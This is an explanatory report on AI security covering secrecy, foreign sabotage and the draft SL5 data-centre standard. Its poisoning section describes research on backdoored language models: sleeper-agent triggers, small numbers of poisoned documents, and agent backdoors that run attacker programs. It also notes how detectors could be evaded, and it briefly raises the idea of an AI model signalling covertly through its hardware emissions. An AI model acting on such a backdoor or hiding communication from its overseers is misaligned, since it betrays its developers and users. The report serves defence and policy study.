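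Even with a working reactor, Germany would also have been a long way from a bomb. The historian Mark Walker argued that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists did not believe a bomb could be ready in time for the war. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians generally think that secret recordings of captured German scientists confirm his explanation. Fermi's silence may have delayed the Germans somewhat, but the evidence does not show that it decided the outcome. Materials mattered more, just as chips matter more for a developer that has stolen a training method.

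### Rediscovery and the value of delay

The graphite research also shows that separate groups can reach the same results at nearly the same time. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other and without any contact, Fermi and Bothe each burned graphite and found that the ash absorbed far fewer neutrons than they expected. Szilard in New York and Hanle in Göttingen then independently suggested that boron was escaping as the graphite burned.

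AI developers can also study one another's products. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and explained how it had trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count reasoning models among the ideas that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A rival that knows an approach works can direct its effort there, even without any of the details.

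Secrecy can reveal information. In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in an American journal that uranium occasionally splits on its own. No American physicist responded in print, and the physicist Herbert York later wrote that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project. A company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject may likewise reveal to its rivals that the subject is worth investigating.

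If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival whose methods are four months behind needs about 1.4 times as much computing power (2^(4/8)), and one a year behind needs about 2.8 times as much. Secrecy would have to keep a rival's methods about 27 months behind to produce Aschenbrenner's factor of 10, and about 53 months behind to produce a factor of 100. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets, but the example of o1 suggests that this is too optimistic for ideas that customers can see at work.

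Delaying rivals even briefly can be worthwhile. If strict secrecy slows a developer's research by 10 per cent, it loses about five weeks of progress a year, so it gains on its rivals if secrecy delays them by more than that. A delay of months would matter much more if AI began to automate research.

Some knowledge should also stay secret for longer than the idea behind o1 did. No product reveals a company's failed experiments, for example, and a rival may have to use its own chips to learn the same thing. Details of how a company cleans its data are similar, and a small team can keep them to itself. A developer that applied its strictest rules only to such knowledge would get much of the delay to rivals while leaving most of its researchers free to talk to one another.

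## How could a foreign state sabotage AI development?

A foreign state could secretly corrupt a rival's model or disable the data centres that train and run it. A corrupted model might serve the attacker for years before anyone noticed, but published experiments have corrupted models this way only when they were far less capable than today's frontier models. Physical attacks, however, are known to disrupt data centres. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and more than six months later the company could not say when they would work again.

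### What a saboteur gains

*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes making a model worse from making it serve someone else. An attacker who makes a rival's model less intelligent, or makes it waste computing power, gains time. Developers test their models constantly, so they would probably notice a large drop in ability, though they might attribute it to their own mistakes. A small drop is easier to hide but gains the attacker less time.

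An attacker could gain more by making a model serve its interests than by simply damaging it. One way is to shift the political opinions the model expresses. A set of test questions can detect this fairly easily, but it is hard to trace the shift back to particular training examples. The attacker could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. IFP, an American think tank, gives the example of a military model that becomes unreliable whenever someone mentions a particular city. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the developer may learn of the backdoor only when the attacker uses it. The most ambitious aim is a secret loyalty, in which the model favours the attacker's interests in many situations.

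Disabling a data centre only delays AI development. The owner knows at once that something has failed but may not know why, since transformers and cooling systems also fail by accident. National security professionals interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* thought China might combine theft with sabotage, copying what it needed from an American developer close to superintelligence and then slowing that developer down in ways China could deny.

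### Experiments with poisoned data

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining). They then use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to make it helpful and safe (post-training). An attacker can poison the data for either stage by getting their own text into it.

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, which persisted most strongly in the largest models, so a developer can't count on such training to remove one. But the researchers had full control of the training that planted the backdoor, so they did not show that an outsider could plant one.

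Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an outsider would need to get into a model's training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

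In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to attack the 13-billion-parameter model, though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of its 260 billion training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for this model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

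Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, with a trigger meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They also post-trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The table shows how often the attack worked at least once in 32 tries, so the rates for a single try would be lower.

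| Model size (parameters) | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string that the attacker must place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived every stage of clean training and was stronger in larger models. It had almost no effect on normal use. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. Without the trigger, the agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

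When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned documents to 2,500, a two-hundredth of the original number, the success rate for the rare string fell from 20 to 1.4 per cent in a single training run.

### What a state could do with these methods

A state could easily put text on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion pages as one route into training data. They also point out that earlier research ignored the cleaning that developers do before training, which may remove some of the planted text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27 per cent of one widely used dataset through Wikipedia alone, more than the share Hu and colleagues used. According to IFP, Russia already operates websites that produce propaganda specifically to influence AI training data,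 which is evidence of an attempt to shift what models say rather than to plant triggers.

It is less clear how much poisoned text a frontier model would require. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same amount of text, so they could not tell whether the share of poisoned text or its absolute amount matters for a complex behaviour. If the absolute amount matters, their 100 million poisoned tokens might be enough for a much larger dataset. If the share matters, an attacker would need 15 billion tokens to poison a 15-trillion-token dataset, the size Meta used for Llama 3. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the absolute amount matters, but they cover only simple behaviours.

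Nobody has shown that poisoned web text can produce the subtler behaviours a state would probably want most. The agents in the 2026 experiment learned to issue one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn to insert a different flaw into each program it writes, or to act on a trigger more complicated than a recognisable piece of text.

Poisoning the web is also imprecise. The attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect, and cannot test the attack on the finished model before its release. Developers in the attacker's own country may collect the same pages. The attacker could tell them what to remove, but then more people would know about the operation.

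Instead of relying on the web, a leading intelligence service could use an insider or an intruder to alter the post-training data, where each example has more influence, or to retrain the model directly. Developers often buy post-training data from outside contractors, whom a service might infiltrate. When Souly and colleagues poisoned post-training data, success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An attacker with this access would be in much the same position as Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors were more sophisticated than any that researchers have yet planted through web text.

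### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer that suspects a backdoor has to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner samples text from the model and looks for suspicious phrases that recur. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. The sample of clean models was also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

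The scanner is best at finding triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's sampling step on a model whose trigger was the kind of obsessive enthusiasm a Harry Potter fan might express. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and an attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade it. A state would presumably test its backdoor against every published detector first.

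Another approach is to detect when a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments on sleeper-agent models in which a simple detector that read the model's internal activity ranked imminent misbehaviour above normal behaviour more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers had built those models themselves, and backdoors planted by a state may look different internally.

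Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger is, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, and the company can block it or require a person to approve it. This is a good defence against an agent that tries to run a hostile program, but a poor one against a model that gives slightly bad advice on a military question, because giving advice is not an obviously forbidden action that the company could block.

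A developer that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) calls effective removal from deployed models an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a training method that made removal more successful without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models its inventors tested. A developer that seriously suspects a backdoor might have to discard the model and train a new one.

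### Why the SL5 Standard quarantines outside data

Because backdoors are hard to find and remove, Thiergart and colleagues try to keep poisoned data from reaching the model. Their draft treats outside data like hardware from an outside supplier, since either may arrive already compromised. The rule covers any data a model might process, including training text, test questions, prompts, code, images, audio and video.

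Incoming data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems. Automated detectors examine it there, release whatever passes, and quarantine anything that looks malicious or that they cannot classify. People then review all of the quarantined data or a sample of it.

The people therefore check what the detectors flag, but they do not read most of what the detectors let through. Reading 15 trillion tokens would take one person about 375,000 years at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. The protection depends almost entirely on the automated detectors, and Thiergart and colleagues say the best ones available are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They list reliable detection among the draft's main open questions and would require companies to invest in research on it.

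A backdoor needs few poisoned documents, which makes filtering them out much harder. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, an attacker who plants 100,000 will succeed even if a filter catches 99.75 per cent. The attacker can also write them as ordinary prose, with no strange format for a filter to recognise. A stricter filter would catch more but would also discard more good text.

A developer could instead have another model rewrite outside text before training on it, as *Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes. Rewriting should remove odd strings and formats, but poison expressed in the meaning of a passage might survive. Relying on fewer, better-known sources would also help, but would leave the developer with less data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that no single organisation can practically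 vet all the public data and outside models it uses.

Even with weak detectors, the staging area means all data must pass through at least some checks. It would not stop an insider who adds poisoned data after inspection.

### Power, cooling and buildings

A data centre full of AI chips needs a large, steady supply of electricity and continuous cooling. The chips stop at once if the power fails, and the operator has to shut them down before they overheat if the cooling fails. An attacker can therefore stop a training run without going near the computers. They could physically damage the power or cooling equipment, or interfere with its industrial controllers, as Stuxnet did with the centrifuge controllers at Natanz.

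Transformers, which convert electricity from the grid to the voltage a site can use, are a weak point because replacements can take a long time to arrive. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that many critical data-centre components are on back-order for several years, and that some come mainly or only from Chinese manufacturers. China could delay an American project by delivering late, and the buyer might blame ordinary shortages. The US government could shorten the wait by giving a priority project first claim on equipment, but it can't make foreign factories produce it faster.

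Gladstone AI, which published that report, also says that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. If the data centre has a useful life of five years (an illustrative figure), six idle months would waste about $200 million of the investment, several thousand times the cost of the attack.

The claim rests largely on the judgement of two people. In November 2024 Gladstone's authors visited a data centre with former special-forces operators, one of whom estimated that someone who already had the necessary parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. Asked how long the repair would take, the site's head of security replied, "A year? Six months at least." Both men had relevant experience, but the published text gives no engineering analysis and redacts the method, so outsiders cannot check either figure. The price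 also appears to cover only equipment, not trained people, reconnaissance or escape.

Gladstone adds that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack. If so, the finding is better evidence of neglect at one site in 2024 than of a permanent advantage for attackers. But Gladstone also reports that the operators found other serious weaknesses during the visit, and that security varied widely between data centres.

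Published security standards barely cover this kind of attack. The SL5 draft lists availability as an aim, but its physical controls mainly concern who may enter and what signals leak out. Its one requirement for the power supply is meant to stop eavesdropping through the power line. The draft is incomplete and is supposed to build on existing government standards, which may fill part of the gap. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews the most widely used standards and finds that they were not designed for AI training and lack a common vocabulary for the sabotage of a training run.

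### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. In the following days, drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fire-fighting, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The company expected restoring power and connectivity to take "at least a day".

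AWS divides its UAE operations into three zones so that a failure in one need not affect the others. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reported that in early March two were badly impaired and the third was still running. By mid-September AWS listed all three as affected. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that AWS had concluded it could not restore one zone or the Bahrain facility. AWS was still repairing the other two zones and gave no completion date.

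Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers in both countries permanently lost data. But most customers in the UAE had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Tom's Hardware also reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the drones did, so the March damage may not account for all the data lost there.

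These strikes are much better evidence than Gladstone's interviews that a physical attack can close a data centre for more than six months. They do not confirm Gladstone's cost estimate, because the published accounts do not include what Iran spent on the operation. They also happened during a war, which made repairs harder and gave Iran little reason to hide its role. A state at peace with the United States would have to weigh the risk of retaliation, or find a method that looked like an accident. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security.

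To protect against open attack, UAE officials have raised the possibility of building data centres underground. Air defences near the sites are another option, though a private company cannot normally operate its own. Either measure would add to the cost of an already expensive project.

### Is sabotage harder to stop than theft?

Sabotage is in some ways easier than theft. A thief has to get terabytes of weights out of the building, which gives the defender a chance to slow or detect the transfer. A saboteur does not have to take anything out, so a limit on outgoing data does not stop him. If he uses poisoned text, the developer may collect it itself as training data. A company also cannot hide a large data centre, because its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from the air.

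Protecting weights from theft can also make sabotage more damaging. The SL5 draft limits the data leaving a weight enclave, which gives developers a strong reason to keep all the chips for a large training run in one facility. A company with only one site would lose six months of computing if that site were shut down for six months, while a company with five equal sites would lose the equivalent of about five weeks of its total output if one were shut down for the same period. Aschenbrenner considers a lead of one or two months too short to allow a long pause for safety, so a loss of six months could matter as much as a theft.

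But sabotage usually does damage that a developer can repair, unlike the theft of a model, which cannot be undone. During training, developers regularly save the state of the model in files called checkpoints. A developer that saves one every hour loses at most an hour of computation when the power fails, and can continue from the last checkpoint once it has working chips. If it keeps a copy at another site with enough chips, it can resume there long before the damaged site reopens, much as AWS's customers did.

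This kind of recovery requires spare chips, which are expensive to leave idle, and extra copies of the weights, each of which is another target for thieves. A saboteur may also attack the checkpoints. FAI therefore recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as one of their most sensitive systems, with strict limits on access and checks that nobody has altered the files.

Checkpoints are less useful against covert corruption. If a developer learns that an intruder altered a model on a certain date, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose only the work done since. But if poisoned documents were scattered through the pretraining data, even early checkpoints may have been trained on some of them. The developer would then have to find those documents and retrain the model, or keep using a model it could no longer trust.

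## What would the buildings, staff rules and supply chains look like?

The buildings, staff rules and supply chains would look much like the rooms, clearances and purchasing rules that the US government uses to protect its secrets, but extended to whole data centres and run by a private company. The most detailed public specification is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as a draft in March 2026. Its rules for walls, doors and wiring are fairly exact because governments have long experience of building secure rooms, but the staff rules are more tentative because a company cannot investigate people the way a government can.

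### Who wrote the SL5 Standard, and what it covers

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, began in March 2025. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Executives from AI developers, data-centre operators and chip makers identify obstacles, while engineers and researchers work out the specifications. In May 2025 Thiergart said the group had around 40 people. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers.

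The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head, a former head at Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a caveat that they do not necessarily endorse everything in it. This is good evidence that the companies' security staff helped to write the draft, but not that any company has agreed to follow it. Thiergart has a stake in the draft's success. According to MATS, a research training programme, she now heads a security lab that is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

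Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and setting up a vetting programme. They wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them. For example, one control requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft sets those locations as every entry and exit of a protected area.

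The draft's 43 controls fall under ten of the catalogue's 20 families. None belongs to the families on incident response or contingency planning, so the draft includes little about recovering from an attack. Later versions will take most of the missing controls from IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information.

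Each company decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5. A developer that set a high threshold could follow every rule and still leave a valuable model under ordinary protection.

### Buildings

Any device that can reach protected information has to be inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure that follows the government's rules for SCIFs. This applies to offices as well as data centres, so researchers in San Francisco would need a Red Zone of their own. Areas with no network path to protected information are "Black Zones", and one building can contain both.

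The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, with no gaps where pipes, ducts and cables pass through. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and those windows cannot open and need shielding against radio and optical spying. The barrier must also muffle sound. At the lower of the two permitted grades of soundproofing, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it.

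People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two doors. The second door opens only after the first has closed, the person has passed at least two identity checks, and sensors have confirmed that nobody slipped in behind. Other sensors monitor every entry point and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is left out in the room, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. A company can't lock a hall of running servers in a container, so a data centre would presumably need the 5-minute response.

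Five minutes is useful only if the guards can deal with whoever set off the alarm. RAND's experts thought an armed break-in, carried out as a state's top-priority operation, would probably succeed against a company with basic protection. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how many guards a site needs or whether they should be armed.

Red Zones also block radio signals and smooth the power supply, so that nobody can read data from the equipment's emissions or from changes in the current. Racks that process protected models need a further layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. That cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Because power falls with the square of distance, an antenna that could have picked up the signal from a kilometre away would have to come within about a centimetre. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled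 whether every rack in an enclave needs this much shielding. They also recommend it because an advanced AI model might vary its machine's emissions to communicate secretly.

Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are banned. Cables that carry data from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone run through hardened conduits with alarms, even when the data is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted data.

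The government's rules for SCIFs were not designed for AI data centres, which need large cooling pipes and heavy power cables, and Thiergart and colleagues think such sites may need additional rules. They would also let a company apply only part of the SCIF rules, depending on whether it is worried mainly about stolen weights or also about sabotage and stolen insights, so two companies could follow the draft and build rather different buildings.

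It is also unclear who should check the result. A government official has to approve a SCIF, but under the draft a company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve a Red Zone, and the company loses money while a finished data centre stands idle. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

Construction workers can also be a security risk. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had hidden listening devices in the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, and it later had to replace the top floors. A developer that inspected only the finished rooms could miss similar devices.

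### Staff

Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on how much access the job gives to protected models and critical systems. Each level includes the obligations of the levels below it.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
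| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Closer | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees | Closer still | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Same interviews, with checks repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of how they use the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after they leave |

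Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's clearance form. Collecting these forms creates a new target, because intruders copied records like these from the Office of Personnel Management.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither half works alone.

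Requiring two people to approve a request helps a great deal if few employees are disloyal. If one custodian in a thousand would help a spy, a group of 40 would include at least one about 4 per cent of the time, but two or more only about 0.08 per cent of the time. This assumes that custodians become disloyal independently, which would not be true if an intelligence service used one of them to recruit another. A busy colleague may also approve a request without reading it. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

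The escort rule could be very hard to follow. The company's whole protected research network has to be inside Red Zones, so every researcher who uses it must either hold SenL-5 or be escorted by someone who does. If one custodian could escort five people, a site with 500 researchers would need 100 custodians on duty. Giving the researchers SenL-5 would remove the need for escorts, but hundreds of people would then hold a level intended for the custodians of the weights.

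The vetting rule may be changing. Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft in June 2026. In an online copy that appears to be a working version, the SL5 Task Force instead refers to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, a much smaller group than everyone who enters a Red Zone.

### What a private employer cannot do

Developers cannot get government security clearances for their staff on their own. According to RAND, a US agency must sponsor each applicant, and the applicant's official duties must require access to classified information. A company's model weights and research ideas are not normally classified, however valuable they are.

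Without that sponsorship, a company has to vet people using records that private employers can lawfully obtain. Government investigators can also search intelligence and law-enforcement files, where a link to a foreign service is most likely to appear. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a company's version will usually lose only the job.

Federal law also prevents most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but exempts the government. Scientists have long disputed how well these tests detect spies, so the restriction may not matter much. Employers generally cannot reject refugees or many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship.

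State laws also limit what a company can require of its staff. Thiergart and colleagues list California's rules on privacy and background checks, and Illinois's law on biometric data, as open problems for monitoring staff. Under the Illinois law, a company needs written consent before it collects fingerprints or face scans, which it might want to use at a mantrap. California also bans most non-compete agreements, which limits what a company can demand of custodians after they leave.

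A company also has less power to punish leaks. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner lists the threat of prison for leaking secrets among the powers that only a government has. A company has to rely on prosecutors to bring a trade-secrets case, as they did against Linwei Ding.

The SL5 Task Force is developing two ways to vet the most trusted staff. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and approves them. This would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. The other is the five-level system, which companies could use without the government, though it would work much better if agencies shared information with them.

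Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how to vet people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that developers need not exclude foreign researchers. AI developers could adapt the technology control plans that companies in other industries have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. Even with such a plan, a developer would have to judge whether a foreign government could pressure an employee's family.

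### One researcher's day

Lena, an invented researcher with SenL-4, works in San Francisco and wants to fine-tune a protected model that runs in a data centre elsewhere. She leaves her phone, watch and wireless headphones outside the Red Zone and passes through the mantrap. A SenL-5 colleague meets her inside and stays with her, and a log records what she does. Her desk is in a windowless room, and her computer connects by cable to a network with no route to the internet.

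First she wants to try her idea on a small, unprotected model. She asks the protected model to write the code, then runs it in a confined part of the research network without waiting for a full human review. This part of her day differs least from the routine at an ordinary company. When she needs a paper published that morning, she can go out to a Black Zone to read it. To use the paper's dataset, she has to wait for it to pass the screening applied to all outside data.

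The experiment works, so Lena prepares to fine-tune the protected model. She submits her code for testing and signing, and two people, including a custodian, approve the run. She can't log in to the enclave and adjust the code as she goes, so if it contains a mistake, the corrected version has to be tested and signed again. When a colleague in London suggests a video call, she has to leave the Red Zone to take it, and she must not discuss protected work outside it.

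Some of the rules apply outside the office. She gives notice before travelling to a conference abroad and reports the foreign contacts she makes there. She also needs to check whether she may accept paid consulting work. If she later becomes a custodian, she will be monitored more closely and will face restrictions after she leaves the company.

She would probably spend less time walking in and out of the Red Zone than waiting for approvals. A company could shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers and automating the tests, but a quick review is more likely to miss something.

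### Suppliers

Fourteen of the 43 controls concern suppliers. Ten of these mostly refer companies to SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chains. A company that follows these controls lists its suppliers by how critical each one is, assesses them continuously, and writes security requirements into their contracts, which the suppliers pass on to their subcontractors. It buys from approved bidders and manufacturers. It also examines critical parts before their first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

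The other four controls concern AI chips. A company has to specify the chips' security features years in advance and test a sample of each delivery. The tests check that the host machine cannot read the chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects unsigned software.

Testing a sample of chips can reveal a common fault but is likely to miss a few altered chips. If 1 per cent of a delivery were faulty, testing 300 chips would find at least one faulty chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If a spy had altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, a sample of the same size would include one of them only about 3 per cent of the time. The tests might also miss a hidden circuit in a sampled chip, because they check only whether the security features work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could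 bypass every other protection.

Buying from several manufacturers would limit the damage from one compromised supplier. The draft requires the devices that encrypt traffic between sites to come from at least two companies. Diversifying the supply of AI chips is much harder. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. Nvidia, AMD and Google design different chips, but all rely heavily on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so a buyer who switches between them may still depend on the same factories.

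Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask for different suppliers only "where feasible", and other precautions where it isn't. They mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chip makers for sensitive work, as a possible source of some components. Private companies need a government contract to use it.

### Aschenbrenner's list and the 2026 draft

The table compares the measures that Aschenbrenner proposed in June 2024 with the March 2026 draft.

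| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | SL5 draft, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped training centres, as secure as the most secure military bases | Air gap, SCIF-style construction, alarms and fences, but no stated requirement for fortifications or an on-site response team | Air gap kept; military protection softened |
| The same protection for data centres that run finished models | Applies to models that the company uses internally; nothing on the network is open to the public | Kept for internal use; customer service left open |
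| Hardware encryption and extreme scrutiny of hardware suppliers | Detailed requirements for chips; mostly existing guidance for other suppliers | Made precise for chips |
| All research staff in a SCIF | Everyone who uses the protected network works in a Red Zone, which the company certifies itself | Largely kept; outside inspection softened |
| Security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave | Five levels of private vetting and monitoring, with restrictions on leavers only at the top level | Made precise, but softened |
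| Several people approve any code before it runs | Tested and signed code in enclaves; two approvals for operations on weights; experiments elsewhere can skip full review | Softened outside enclaves |
| Few outside dependencies; networks that meet top-secret requirements | Supplier checks; remaining controls based on a standard for secret information | Softened |
| Constant test attacks by the NSA or a similar body | Tests of whether data can be removed, at intervals the company chooses; no outside tester named | Left open |

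The draft also includes two important measures missing from Aschenbrenner's list: the hardware limit on data leaving an enclave and the screening of incoming data. The limit on outgoing data may partly make up for the weaker vetting, because a disloyal employee with valid credentials still could not quickly send the weights over the network. It would not stop that employee from describing a research idea to someone.

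Most of the measures that were softened depend on powers companies lack. Aschenbrenner assumed the government would help, whereas Thiergart and colleagues specify what a company could do alone and note where the government has something better to offer, including clearances, approved chip makers and stronger encryption devices. They also say they tried to account for competition and the need for fast research. They may therefore have made some rules milder because companies would not accept stricter ones, rather than because they thought the milder rules would stop an intelligence service. The published text does not show which reason applies to which rule.

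### NIST's own draft

NIST has also begun to write guidance for AI data centres. It published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and accepted public comments until 25 September. SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, power and cooling controls, staff and the wider supply chain to a related project, so it offers no official alternative to most of the rules above.

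The two documents also assume different kinds of data centre. Guo and Tomlinson describe one that may serve many outside customers and exchange data with other systems, while the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a closed network for a developer's own research. Guo and Tomlinson say that high-security sites can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, whereas the SL5 draft makes a hardware limit on outgoing data the last line of defence for the weights. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions but do not require approval by two people. Their document is a survey of threats with basic recommendations, from which NIST intends to develop fuller guidelines. Private companies can choose whether to follow NIST's guidance.

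It does cover some dangers that the SL5 draft barely discusses. One is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. It works independently of the server's main operating system, so an intruder who controls it can evade many ordinary defences and may keep access even after a complete reinstallation of the software. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that defective chips sometimes produce wrong answers without reporting an error. A saboteur could disguise small errors in a training run as chip faults, and a developer might spend weeks looking for a saboteur when the cause was a bad chip.

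Hardware in the largest AI data centres reportedly fails daily, and sometimes hourly. At an SL5 site, a technician without SenL-5 would need an escort for every repair, and critical replacement parts would need inspection before use. The company could reduce visits by leaving broken machines in place and switching to spares, but it would have to buy more chips than it uses.

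## How well do AI companies protect themselves now?

Anthropic says it is highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its models, but its definition of "most attackers" excludes foreign intelligence services that target the company specifically. None of the other developers compared below publicly claims a stronger defence. Outsiders have few ways to check the companies' claims.

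### Which attackers the companies say they can stop

Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would then protect it. The research organisation METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table compares six developers, mainly using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The entries for Meta and xAI come from 2025 policies that predate their current models.

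| Developer and date | Attackers it says it can stop | Attackers it excludes or does not mention | What would trigger more |
|---|---|---|---|
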